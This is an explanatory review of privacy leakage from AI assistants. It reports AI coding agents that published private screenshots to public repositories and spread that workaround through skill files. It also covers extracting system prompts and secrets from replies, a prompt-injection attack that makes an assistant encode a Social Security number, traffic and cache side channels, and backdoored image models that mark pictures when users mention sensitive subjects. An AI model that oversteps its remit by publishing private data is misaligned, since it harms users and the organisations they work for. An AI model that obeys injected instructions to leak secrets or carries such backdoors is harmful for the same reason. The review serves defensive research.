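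The researchers also wrote a system prompt and tested whether it could be recovered from four models. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the recovered text scored 0.72 on average. Telling the models not to reveal the prompt only reduced the average to 0.68, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher with the instruction than without it. Giving the models a long description of known attacks reduced the average to 0.59. Operators should therefore assume that users can find out roughly what a system prompt says, and should keep passwords out of it.

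### Reconstructing a prompt from its effects

An attacker may be able to recover a hidden prompt without asking about it. The probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens depend on all the text before them, including the hidden prompt. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, replaced one word in a passage with a synonym and found that the probabilities still differed many words later. They then trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from the probabilities. On Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, it recovered 27% of prompts exactly. Nazir and Finlayson (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities from several steps of a reply, which raised the share of exact recoveries from 17% to 60% in one case.

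Seeing the probabilities of a model's possible next words can let a user get around a refusal. Zhou, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Exploiting the Shadows*, asked models to repeat confidential documents. The most likely first word might begin an apology while the sixth most likely began a copy of the document, so a user who could see the lower-ranked words could follow the copy instead.

Many services don't show token probabilities, but some let users make a chosen token more or less likely. An attacker can work out a token's probability from how much it must be boosted to become the model's first choice. Doing this for a whole vocabulary takes hundreds of thousands of requests.

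In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) recovered hidden prompts using only the text of a model's replies. They collected 64 replies to each prompt and trained a small model to reconstruct the prompt from them. It recovered 21% of prompts exactly from the chat version of Llama-2 7B and 41% from the version without chat training. To recover system prompts, they used four ordinary requests, such as asking an assistant to describe itself or suggest questions. These requests contained nothing hostile for a filter to detect.

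With system prompts from real apps, the method recovered the general meaning but hardly any of the wording. A judge model rated 65.5% of the reconstructed prompts as likely to produce replies similar to those from the originals. The paper emphasises a similarity score, which was 90 out of 100 for these apps, but high scores are easy to get. In the same paper, hostile requests averaged about 86 without recovering any prompt exactly.

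The method also can't find instructions that don't affect the replies it's given. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of a history tutor that becomes a technology forecaster when the user types a certain word. Without that word, the replies come only from the history tutor. It makes sense that replies reveal a system prompt, since it is supposed to affect all of them. But Maya's PIN isn't supposed to affect anything her assistant writes to Tom, so one might expect no trace of it in those replies.

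### Guessing a secret number

Fairoze and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. One side places a secret in a model's context window. The other side, the adversary, sends the model permitted requests and guesses the secret from the text of the replies alone. The adversary may not ask for the secret.

Before the game, the adversary practises on the same model through its public service. It writes its own system prompts containing secrets it has chosen, collects the replies and learns how they vary with the secret. In the game, it picks the value that best explains the replies r₁ to r_k to its requests p₁ to p_k:

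guess = the value s that maximises P(r₁ | p₁, s) × … × P(r_k | p_k, s)

The researchers mostly estimated these probabilities by training a small language model, called a decoder, to read a reply and give the probability of each digit of the secret. They trained separate decoders for each of eight models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The system prompt gave each model a random secret code, with instructions never to reveal, hint at or encode it. When the researchers asked for the code directly, the models refused in all 160 attempts.

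They then gave the models 18 kinds of ordinary task, including lists of random numbers, tables, recipes and quizzes. These are the best results over all tasks and decoders:

| Length of secret | Chance of guessing it all | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 10% | 100% on six models, 99% on Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% on GPT-5.4 nano |
| 2 digits | 1% | 100% on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 4 digits | 0.01% | 82% on Claude Opus 4.6, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
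| 8 digits | 0.000001% | 41% of individual digits on Gemini 3.1 Pro |

For two-digit secrets, the decoders had practised on examples of every value in the test. This is realistic because an attacker can easily practise on all 100 values. For four-digit secrets, only 5 of the 98 test values had appeared in the main practice data, so the decoders must have learned something more general about how replies vary.

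The adversary recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus by working through them one digit at a time. It guessed the first digit, asked for random numbers beginning with that digit, and used the replies to guess the next. Without this method, it recovered 44%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method lowered the recovery rate from 44% to 23%.

The paper describes Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano as resistant because the decoders never beat chance on these models for secrets of four or more digits. This isn't quite consistent with its results for eight-digit secrets. The best combination of task and decoder guessed the first digit correctly more than 30% of the time on every model except GPT-5.4 nano, where it was right 19% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Since these are the best results from many combinations, luck could plausibly explain 19% but not 30%. GPT-5.4 nano therefore looks resistant,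 but Grok 4.1 Fast may leak a little.

Fairoze and colleagues also measured the leaks in bits. If the decoder gives the correct digit a probability of q, the remaining uncertainty is −log₂ q bits. They averaged this over the test secrets and added it up over the digits. A decoder that has learned nothing gives every digit a probability of 10%, which leaves 6.64 bits for a two-digit secret. The best decoders left 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.06 for Opus, 5.21 for Grok 4, and 6.62 for GPT-5.4 nano, whose replies therefore leaked almost nothing.

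Opus's figure of 2.06 bits is consistent with the adversary recovering every two-digit secret, because a decoder can favour the correct digit without being confident. If it gives each correct digit a probability of 50% and divides the rest among the other nine, it will always guess correctly but still have two bits of uncertainty across the two digits.

The attack was cheap for short secrets. At August 2026 prices, the practice queries needed to recover two digits cost about $54 on Opus. The digit-by-digit attack on four-digit secrets needed 200,000 queries, which cost about $5,000 in total on Opus and $11,400 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker pays this only once per model, because the same decoder works on anyone whose assistant runs on that model.

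### What kinds of reply leak

Almost all the leakage of two-digit secrets came from requests for numbers of the same length as the secret. Recipes, quizzes and creative paragraphs did not detectably leak the secret on any model, even when the request called for many numbers. Tom would therefore learn little about Maya's PIN from emails about meetings, but he might learn something if he asked her assistant for a hundred random four-digit codes for a raffle.

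A separate experiment with one-digit secrets suggests that ordinary conversation can leak information too. Fairoze and colleagues took 178 requests that real people had sent to chatbots and deleted every digit from the replies before analysing them. They could still recover the secret more often than chance on all six models tested. A decoder based on the meaning of Opus's replies was right 61% of the time, and one based mainly on the length of GPT-5.4's replies was right 41% of the time. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the secrets among the replies, so the result wasn't an artifact of the method.

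Nobody knows why a hidden digit, such as 7, should change the length of an answer about something else. A single digit is also little information.

### How avoiding a number reveals it

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that the main cause is suppression. A model told to protect a number avoids writing it, even where it would sometimes appear by chance, so an observer can identify the number from its absence.

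Suppose the secret is 47 and the model lists 500 random values from 00 to 99. It never picks 47 and is equally likely to pick any of the other 99 values. An observer can then look for values missing from the list. Each of the other values has a probability of (98/99)⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of never appearing, so on average about 0.6 of them will also be missing. A little more than half the time, 47 is the only missing value. Otherwise, the observer has to guess among the few missing values. Overall, the observer identifies the secret about 75% of the time, compared with 1% for a random guess without the list.

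A single short list of values reveals very little, because the observer's guess would be right only about 1.2% of the time with 20 values and 2.7% with 100. With 1,000 values, the guess would almost always be right.

Real models don't pick "random" numbers evenly, which can help the adversary. If a model normally picks 47 for 5% of its values, the chance of 47 being absent from 100 values is only 0.6%, so its absence already suggests that it is the secret. The adversary can learn these preferences during practice. On the other hand, models often suppress the secret only partly. Opus still wrote it about 37% as often as chance would predict.

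The best evidence for suppression comes from tests with decoys. The researchers put several numbers of the same length in the context window and told the model to protect only one, leaving the others as decoys. The decoders recovered the protected number far more often than chance from four of the six models tested, but never did better than about chance on the decoys. If the models reacted to every number in their context, the decoders should have recovered the decoys too. Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote the protected number.

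In the same experiment, the recovery rate depended heavily on the setting for some models. When the researchers introduced a two-digit number as a secret code with little else in the context, they recovered it 38% of the time from Opus and 49% from GPT-5.4. When the number was one line in a memory file with other figures, the rates fell to 3% and 1%. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 54% and 62%. For four-digit numbers in a cluttered memory file, the rate was 0.3% for Opus and 1.2% for Gemini. These rates are 30 and 115 times chance, but an attacker would still nearly always be wrong.

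Suppression also predicts that a more forceful instruction should produce a larger leak. To test this, Fairoze and colleagues took decoders trained on their standard instruction and used them on replies written under other wordings. The table shows how many digits of two-digit secrets they recovered, where chance is 10%:

| Model | Long formal policy | Standard instruction | One short sentence | Line in a memory file |
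|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% | 66% |

On Opus and GPT-5.4, the decoders did better on the formal policy than on the wording they had practised on, even though the policy was unfamiliar to them. This makes it less likely that a decoder would do badly on the short sentence simply because it had practised on a different wording. The researchers' explanation is therefore more convincing, although each figure is based on only ten secrets.

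General privacy instructions reduced oversharing in most tests of ordinary tasks, but an emphatic instruction to protect a particular number may make that number easier to infer. It would be a mistake for operators to drop such instructions for this reason alone, because an assistant that states a PIN outright does far more harm than one that avoids it in random lists.

The evidence from training is harder to interpret. A two-digit secret has 6.64 bits of uncertainty. In tests of the open model OLMo-3-32B-Think at several stages of its training, its replies left 2.91 bits at the first stage and 1.37 after the last. The largest drop came when the model learned to follow instructions from examples, which fits the idea that obedience increases leakage. But the first-stage model had already revealed more than half of the secret's information, with little training in obeying an instruction to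 keep a secret. It may instead have been repeating numbers from its context.

Across the eight commercial models, those that suppressed the secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between models that hardly suppress or leak and models that do both. Among the three leakiest models, the correlation was only 0.50, which is no evidence of a relationship with so few models. Opus suppressed the secret less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more. Some models may also be more sensitive to everything in their context, which would increase both measures without one causing the other. The correlation supports the idea that suppression causes some of the leakage, but it can't show how much.

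The paper's claim that more capable models leak more is even weaker. It relies on OLMo's training stages and on a correlation between models' public rankings and how varied their numbers are. The correlation stops being statistically significant if either of two models is left out, and the researchers call it suggestive.

### Inferring what an assistant remembers

Most private facts aren't random numbers, so Fairoze and colleagues ran a second experiment using one of the invented people from CIMemories. They gave Opus 15 randomly selected memories about this person, along with everyday tasks such as writing an email. The adversary then had to judge from the reply whether a particular memory had been in the context window.

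A classifier trained on Opus's replies had an advantage (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) of 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a judge model that only looked for statements of the memory in the text.

The classifier's advantage over the judge is smaller when both have the same false-alarm rate. The classifier identified 63.8% of the memories that were present, but it also gave a false alarm for about 32% of those that weren't. The judge identified 8.2%, with false alarms for 2.4%. When the classifier's false-alarm rate was lowered to match the judge's, it identified 14.0%, 1.7 times as many as the judge. The replies therefore did contain information that the judge missed, but an observer who kept false alarms this low would still overlook most memories.

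In one example, Opus wrote an email explaining changes in the person's productivity at work. The classifier correctly identified a memory about reading two books on adoption as part of the context, although the email never mentions it. But the classifier also misidentifies about a third of absent memories as present, so the average over many replies is better evidence than one correct answer.

Tom would also learn very little about Maya from a single result. Suppose he thinks there is a 1% chance that her assistant has a note about epilepsy. A positive result from a classifier with these error rates would raise that chance to only about 2%. Each further positive result would double the odds again if the classifier's errors were independent, but its errors on similar emails probably aren't.

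The experiment used only one person's profile, and the classifier detected whether a memory was present, but not its contents. For Maya, though, learning that a note about epilepsy exists would be enough. A company might also care less about any one person than about screening thousands for signs of pregnancy or debt, and even a modest advantage could be useful for such screening.

### When the attacker designs the code

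The paper's third experiment is a different kind of attack, although the abstract presents it as a consequence of the same leakage. The target was a personal assistant whose memory file contained a nine-digit US Social Security number. The researchers used prompt injection to make the assistant encode each digit as a feature of its reply that a reader wouldn't recognise as a number. Because the adversary had chosen the code, it didn't have to learn any faint patterns.

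The researchers ran 70 trials on each of two models, with up to 256,000 tokens in the context. They recovered the first digit in 97% of trials on Opus and 89% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. After a second request, they recovered the whole number in 74% of all trials on Opus and 41% on Gemini. Neither model revealed the number when asked directly.

In 69 of the 70 Opus trials, however, the model also wrote the Social Security number in plain text while working out how to encode it. A simple filter would have caught that if it checked all the text the model produced. Gemini never wrote the number in plain text, so the Gemini results are better evidence that an injection can get a secret past such a filter.

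Neither result shows that a nine-digit number leaks from ordinary replies. In the experiments without an injection, the adversary recovered short random codes, and it knew their length and which model it was dealing with. The strongest results also came from system prompts that singled out one value to protect. Real secrets could be easier or harder to recover than these codes. People choose predictable PINs, which are easier to guess, but a secret written in ordinary language has no fixed list of possible values for a decoder to choose from.

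### Length and timing on the network

Most chat services send an assistant's reply in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but adds only a fixed amount to its size, so an internet provider or anyone watching a café's wireless network can still see how long each piece is and when it arrives.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise the subject of a question from the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces of the reply. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with up to 11,716 questions on other subjects. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% at detecting the money-laundering question, on a measure that combines how many targets it finds with how many of its alarms are correct.

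They also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 was on the target subject. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations without any false alarms. The researchers advise caution about this projection. Even if a classifier gave no false alarms on all 11,716 other questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 4,000. At that rate, and with 20% of the targets found, only about 7% of the alarms would be correct. Their data is good evidence that traffic reveals the subject of a conversation, but there is too little of it to show that mass surveillance would be this accurate.

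Providers can reduce the leak by adding random padding to each piece, sending several tokens together, or inserting fake pieces. On models where these defences worked relatively poorly, each lowered the classifier's score by only about 3 to 5 percentage points, from around 98%. Sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most other models, but it makes the text appear less smoothly. Fake pieces keep the text smooth but double or triple the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding after McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem. The two researchers think the remaining leak is probably not a practical risk with current techniques.

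Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded the network traffic from 60,000 encrypted chats and 2,838 jobs done by teams of agents. Using only this traffic, they identified which of ten models had written a reply in 97.7% of cases, and which of six kinds of request a user had made in 76.7%. They identified which of ten kinds of job a team was doing in up to 90.7% of cases, and could still detect the jobs from a single agent's traffic.

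These tests made the observer's task easier than it would be in practice. The chats came from only 60 different requests to fairly small open models, and all the agent teams used the same 3-billion-parameter model. The observer also knew every possible answer in advance and had examples of each, while real traffic would include many activities the observer had never seen. But an observer who only wants to know whether a law firm's agents are analysing contracts or writing code faces a problem much like the test.

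Another customer of the same service may also be able to learn something from timing. When many requests start with the same text, a provider can save its work on that text in a cache and reuse it. *CacheProbe* (2026) explains that a request whose beginning is already cached gets its first token sooner. If customers share a cache, one can send a guess at another's text and see whether the reply starts unusually quickly. *Mirage* (2026) separates this delay before the first token from the delays between later tokens, which mostly reflect how fast the model writes.

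*CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the strength of this signal depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the hardware and how busy the system is, so some shared caches are easier to exploit than others. A provider can prevent the leak by giving each customer a separate cache, but it then has to repeat work that a shared cache would save. Padding the replies doesn't help, because the attacker measures replies to its own requests and doesn't need to see the victim's.

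### Making replies independent of the secret

Filtering the text of replies can't prevent leaks that depend on what the replies leave out. A filter that deletes Maya's PIN wherever it appears could even create such a leak. If her assistant lists random four-digit codes and the filter removes only hers, anyone who collects enough lists will notice that her PIN never appears.

For secrets with a small set of possible values, Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models to write the protected value as often as any other. In the toy case, 47 would make up about 1% of the random values, like every other number. The assistant would sometimes write the secret, but a reader could no longer identify it by its absence. The researchers don't know how to extend this to facts in ordinary language, because nobody can list all the phrases whose frequency would have to stay the same.

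Differential privacy offers a more general approach, by limiting how much the secret can change the probability of each next token. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, run the model on the context both with and without the words marked as sensitive. They then mix the two sets of probabilities:

p = λ × p(with the secret) + (1 − λ) × p(without it)

At each step, the program chooses the largest λ between 0 and 1 that keeps the mixture within a set distance of the version without the secret. Suppose the next word has a 60% chance of being "Sorry" if the health note is in the window and a 40% chance if it isn't. With λ = 0.25, the chance becomes 45%, so the difference an observer could detect falls from 20 percentage points to 5. If the two versions are already within that distance, λ can be 1 and the reply isn't affected.

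Privacy losses still add up over a reply. At ε = 0.01 per token, the total for a 200-token reply could reach 2, so the secret could make a particular reply up to 7.4 times as likely. Thareja and colleagues use an accounting method that often gives a lower total.

The method was designed for rewriting documents and has several drawbacks in an assistant. Each separately protected group of words requires another run of the model for every token. These runs can happen in parallel, so the reply takes about as long as usual but uses more computing power. Someone also has to mark everything sensitive, and the guarantee assumes that one group of words doesn't reveal another. If "epilepsy" were marked but the name of Maya's neurology clinic weren't, the reply could still point to the diagnosis. A company that can only get finished text from a model provider can't use the method, because the method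 needs the model's token probabilities.

*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) addresses a different task, in which a model writes text based on many people's records and no single record should have much influence. For each possible next token, the method measures how much adding each record to an context without records changes the model's score. It limits each change to between −C and C, then averages the changes over all B records, so one record can shift the score by at most C/B.

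InvisibleInk needs less than four to eight times the computing power of normal generation to produce long readable text, while earlier methods needed about 100 times. It would suit a hospital that wants realistic but artificial notes based on hundreds of patients, but it wouldn't help with Maya's email, where B is 1.

A third approach changes the text before it reaches the model. *DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces words at random on the user's computer and sends the altered text to an outside provider. Any answer the provider computes from the altered text has the same privacy guarantee as that text. But the random changes can corrupt names and numbers the answer needs, so a program on the user's computer puts the original words back in the returned answer. Anyone who receives the finished answer therefore sees those words, even though the provider never does.

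## Leaks through screenshots, shared pictures and generated images

A filter that reads only text can't find private information in a picture. Maya's assistant can leave her diagnosis out of its message to Tom and still attach a screenshot of her calendar that shows the name of the clinic. In attacks such as EchoLeak, the stolen data was in the picture's web address. A picture can also leak information through what it shows, through text stored in its file, or through patterns too faint for a person to see.

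### PixelLeak

Developers often ask a coding agent to change part of an app and show reviewers how it looked before and after. On GitHub, reviewers discuss a proposed change on a page called a pull request. A person can add a screenshot there by dragging it into the browser, but until September 2026, GitHub's command-line program, which agents use, could add only text.

Many agents got around this by creating a public repository (a store for a project's files), uploading the screenshots there and linking to them from the private pull request. This made the screenshots visible to everyone, not just the reviewers. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security company Glow, counted more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had exposed in more than 900 repositories.

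Glow doesn't name the organisations, but says they include one of the world's largest technology companies and a leading AI developer. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a correction to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. A financial services firm exposed a withdrawal screen for a named client and two recordings of the console it uses to move money.

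There was no attacker in these cases. The screenshots were suitable for the reviewers, but the agents put them where strangers could see them too, so only the recipient was wrong among the five parameters of contextual integrity. The agent that sent Nora the whole to-do list made a different mistake, choosing the wrong content for its recipient.

Glow reproduced the leak with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Opus 5. The task was to change the colour of a header in a private version of Minesweeper and show the result. The agent reasoned that GitHub couldn't display pictures from a private repository in a pull request, because GitHub fetches them without signing in. It was also trying to keep the private repository free of everything except one file. It concluded that it had to "host the PNGs elsewhere" and created a public repository for them. The reasoning Glow quotes covers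 whether reviewers could see the pictures but doesn't address who else could see them.

The agent was wrong to think it had no private option. Agendrix's *gh-attach*, an add-on for GitHub's command-line program, stores the pictures in the private repository, outside its visible branches, where only signed-in users with access can see them. According to the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms (2026), the original version of this add-on dates from April 2026, three months before the earliest leak for which Glow gives a date. The agent may not have known about the add-on, but it could still have left the screenshots on the developer's computer and reported that it couldn't attach them.

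### How the workaround spread unnoticed

In about a third of the affected organisations, developers were using gitshot, an open-source tool that puts screenshots in a public repository unless the user chooses a private one. At several large organisations, agents found the tool and started using it themselves. Heaton (2026) notes in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that the tool's documentation warns that the repository is public.

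Agents also passed the workaround on through skills, which are files of reusable instructions that agents load for particular kinds of work. At one software company, agents began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill to use on every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release. Because the skill presents the public upload as normal procedure, an agent that loads it has little reason to question the upload.

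The companies' usual checks missed the pictures for several reasons. In 93% of cases, the pictures were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a company that searched only its own GitHub account wouldn't find them. Some pictures were attached to a release (a packaged version of a project), and release attachments don't appear in the repository's list of files. Finally, the scanners that companies use to find leaked secrets read text, so they miss a password in a screenshot unless they first extract the text from the picture.

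The totals come only from Glow, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software that controls what agents can do. Heaton points out that Glow hasn't published how it found or counted the images. He also reports that The Hacker News, a security news site, checked gitshot's code, found that it makes screenshots public by default, and counted about 130 public repositories that the tool had created. This fits Glow's finding that over 100 public accounts had leaked work through gitshot, but it leaves most of the 900 repositories unconfirmed. We also can't estimate how likely an agent is to publish a screenshot from these counts, because that would require knowing how many agents received the same request and handled it safely.

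GitHub (2026) removed the original obstacle on 1 September, eight days before Glow began notifying the organisations, by releasing a version of its command-line program that can attach pictures and videos directly. The feature only helps agents that have the updated program, and it doesn't work on Enterprise Server, the edition of GitHub that companies run themselves. Agents that follow an old skill file may also continue to use a public repository. Pictures that are already public stay public until someone deletes them, and Heaton advises companies to assume that outsiders have copied them and to replace any password or key they show.

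To prevent further leaks, Glow recommends configuring agents so they can't work unattended (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*). Heaton suggests a narrower rule that a person must approve any step that makes something public. This would interrupt developers less often and would still have stopped the agent in Glow's test before it created the repository. He advises companies to enforce the rule through the agent's permissions, because the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt.

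### Attaching pictures that shouldn't be shared

The reviewers in the PixelLeak cases were supposed to see the pictures, but an agent may also send a picture to someone who should never see it. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 1,026 pictures, using each in one situation where sharing it is appropriate and one where it isn't. One example, from the paper's instructions for creating the situations, is a photograph of someone in traditional dress at a festival. The event's photographer may send it to a cultural archivist, but not to an employer screening the person for a job.

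The pictures came from an existing collection of photographs labelled for the private information they contain. GPT-4o wrote the situations, expanded each into a six-sentence story and revised it up to three times. A picture stayed in the test only if both of its stories met the researchers' standards. The researchers then turned each story into a record of an agent working in a simulated office with email, messaging and a file store, and cut the record off just before the agent sent anything. The tested model took the last step, and GPT-4o judged whether it had leaked private information.

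These are the results for 5 of the 11 models:

| Model | Shared the picture when appropriate | Shared the picture when inappropriate | Leaked sensitive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.0% | 56.9% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.3% | 90.4% | 40.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 97.3% | 82.1% | 38.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.1% | 82.1% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 97.4% | 91.6% | 45.2% |

(The paper is inconsistent about GPT-4o's text leaks, giving 43.7% in its discussion and 40.9% in its full results. Its figures for pictures agree.)

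Every model leaked pictures far more often than text, and most were only slightly more likely to share a picture when sharing was appropriate than when it wasn't. The difference was 8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 35 for GPT-5, and between 5 and 15 for the other nine models.

When asked, the models could usually tell which situations were inappropriate. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that GPT-4o answered correctly in about 90% of the inappropriate cases, yet it still shared the picture in 90% of them. On average, 59% of the picture leaks involved only attaching the file, without describing what it showed, so a filter that reads the message text would have missed these leaks.

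The gap between pictures and text may come partly from how the researchers wrote the stories. Each story includes one piece of text that the agent may send and another that it should hold back, so the agent can be helpful without leaking text. The picture has no such substitute, because Wang and Zhang selected stories in which it was important to the task. When sharing is inappropriate, the agent can protect the picture only by doing a less complete job. The results are therefore good evidence that these models put the task first when it conflicts with privacy. They are weaker evidence that models are worse at protecting pictures than text, and they don't measure how often an assistant attaches a private photograph in ordinary use.

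Wang and Zhang tried four additional instructions on two models. The table shows how often each model shared the picture:

| Instruction | Mistral Large 3, inappropriate | Mistral Large 3, appropriate | Qwen3-VL 8B, inappropriate | Qwen3-VL 8B, appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 97.3% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| Inspect the picture using a checklist | 62.9% | 90.4% | 76.3% | 90.2% |
| Use a set format to refuse | 63.5% | 93.3% | 54.8% | 86.4% |
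| Reason before sharing | 8.6% | 13.4% | 69.1% | 91.0% |
| Check whether sharing fits privacy norms | 29.6% | 92.0% | 13.1% | 90.4% |

Asking for reasoning made Mistral refuse almost everything but had little effect on Qwen. The question about privacy norms worked much better: both models leaked far less and still shared most of the pictures they should have. Goel and Gurevych had similar success by making agents name the recipient and decide what was appropriate before writing. The checklist may have helped less because seeing what was in the picture wasn't the main difficulty.

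None of the models in the test is current (GPT-5 came out in August 2025), so newer models may do better. Glow's test with Opus 5 shows that a newer model can still expose pictures, but that test involved a different mistake and gives no rate to compare.

### Recovering the prompt from a picture

A generated picture can also reveal its prompt, the text someone used to make it. The prompt is easiest to find in the metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture. Some programs for running image models on a personal computer, such as ComfyUI, save the prompt and settings in the image file by default. This helps users reproduce a picture later, but it also lets anyone who receives the original file read the prompt. Many social networks remove metadata from uploaded pictures, but email attachments usually keep it.

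A prompt saved in an image's metadata is a greater risk when an agent writes it, because the user may never see it. Suppose Maya wants a card for the colleagues who covered for her, and her assistant asks an image program for "a cheerful card from Maya, back at work after a seizure". Even if the card shows only flowers, the prompt in its metadata would mention the seizure. Removing the metadata before sending the card prevents this leak without changing how the card looks.

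Even without metadata, an observer can try to infer the prompt from the picture. A program can describe the picture and then search for wording that would make an image model produce something similar. This can recover the subject and style, which are visible in the picture. It can't reliably recover the exact words, because many prompts can produce nearly the same picture, and it can't recover words that had no visible effect. If a generated card shows only flowers, for example, nobody could tell from the picture alone that the prompt mentioned a seizure.

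### Traces of an earlier conversation

A unified multimodal model might reveal earlier parts of a conversation in an image, because it reads and generates both text and images within the same conversation. If Maya discusses her epilepsy with such a model and later asks it for a picture of a bicycle, her earlier messages are still in the context window when it generates the picture. An image program that receives only a short prompt can't reveal the rest of the conversation.

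In *The Poisoned Conversation*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier messages in a conversation affect the pictures generated later by two open models, BAGEL and OmniGen2. They wrote pairs of conversations that ended with the same picture request but differed in whether the user had mentioned a sensitive subject. For each of five subjects, they generated 500 pictures from each version. Another model converted the pictures into lists of numbers that represent their content, and a simple classifier learned to distinguish the two groups of pictures.

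The classifier did little better than guessing on BAGEL's pictures, and the researchers saw almost no difference between them. OmniGen2's pictures carried stronger traces, most clearly of pregnancy. Some of them changed visibly even though the request had nothing to do with pregnancy. A user might notice such a change before sharing the picture.

The results for BAGEL rule out an obvious leak but not a faint one. The researchers tested each classifier on only a tenth of the pictures, or about 100. Someone guessing at random on 100 pictures would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the test could easily fail to distinguish a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% from guessing. Fairoze and colleagues needed far more data to find some of the faint traces in text. The largest leaks they found also seemed to come from instructions to protect a secret, which the BAGEL conversations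 didn't include.

### Hidden marks from a tampered model

Someone who can alter the model can make its pictures carry a much more reliable trace of what the user said earlier. Braun and colleagues trained BAGEL and OmniGen2 to add an invisible mark to a picture if the user had previously mentioned a chosen subject, such as depression. They call these marks privacy-leaking watermarks, though people ordinarily use watermarks to identify who or what made a picture.

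The attack could affect people who run a model on their own computer to keep their conversations private. An attacker publishes a tampered copy of an open model, and someone downloads it. The conversations stay on that person's computer, but if they post one of the model's pictures online, the attacker can download it and check for the mark.

The attack has two stages. These models first generate a compressed version of a picture, a grid of numbers z, which a decoder then turns into the visible image. In the first stage, the researchers trained a small network to turn a 48-bit message m into a slight change to this grid, δ(m). They trained a second network, the extractor, to recover the message from the finished picture:

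picture = decode(z + δ(m))

recovered message = extract(encode(picture))

Training rewarded accurate recovery and penalised visible differences between the marked and unmarked versions.

In the second stage, the researchers fine-tuned the image model on pairs of conversations that asked for the same picture. Training moved the model towards the marked version when the conversation included the sensitive statement, and otherwise kept its output close to the original model's. Picture quality collapsed without that constraint on the other conversations. Each stage took about three hours on a single high-end graphics processor, so an attacker wouldn't need the resources of a large company.

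The message is a fixed 48-bit code for one subject and doesn't contain the user's words. The attacker recovers bits from a picture and counts how many match the code. If the bits from an unmarked picture were random, 24 would match on average, and 33 or more would match less than 1% of the time. So the attacker can choose a threshold that few unmarked pictures reach.

Braun and colleagues tested 13 subjects using new wordings of each statement. For pregnancy, for example, the training conversations included "I am expecting" and the test included "My due date is coming up next month". They also put up to three unrelated exchanges between the statement and the picture request. The table shows how often they detected the mark at a false-positive rate of 1%, with ranges for the different numbers of exchanges:

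| Subject | OmniGen2 | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|
| Having depression | 100% | 94–100% |
| Being Hindu | 99–100% | 91–98% |
| Being pregnant | 59–80% | 96–98% |
| Average of ten others | 42–60% | 73–92% |

These pictures came from the same kind of request as those used in training. With a different collection of requests, BAGEL's average for the ten other subjects fell to between 37% and 66%. Across both models, both collections and all 13 subjects, the average was 70%, so the 100% highlighted in the paper's summary is the best case.

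One model can also carry marks for several subjects. In a test on OmniGen2, three subjects each had a different message, and the extractor identified the right one in all 1,500 marked pictures.

The marks survived most of the changes a picture might go through online. Braun and colleagues tried seven changes, including resizing, blurring and compression, but not cropping. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they detected an average of 95.3% of the marks on OmniGen2 and 96.7% on BAGEL, compared with 95.6% and 97.5% in the unchanged pictures. Heavy JPEG compression did the most damage. In the worst case, it reduced detection from 100% to 67% at a stricter false-positive rate of 1%.

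An attacker who searched the web for marked pictures would still get many false alarms. Suppose 10,000 pictures come from the tampered model, and 100 of them were generated after a mention of the sensitive subject. At the average detection rate, the attacker would correctly flag 70 pictures and wrongly flag 99. Pictures from other sources would add false alarms, but the researchers measured the false-positive rate only on pictures from the tampered models. The attack would be more dangerous to someone who posts many pictures, because the attacker could combine the results from all of them.

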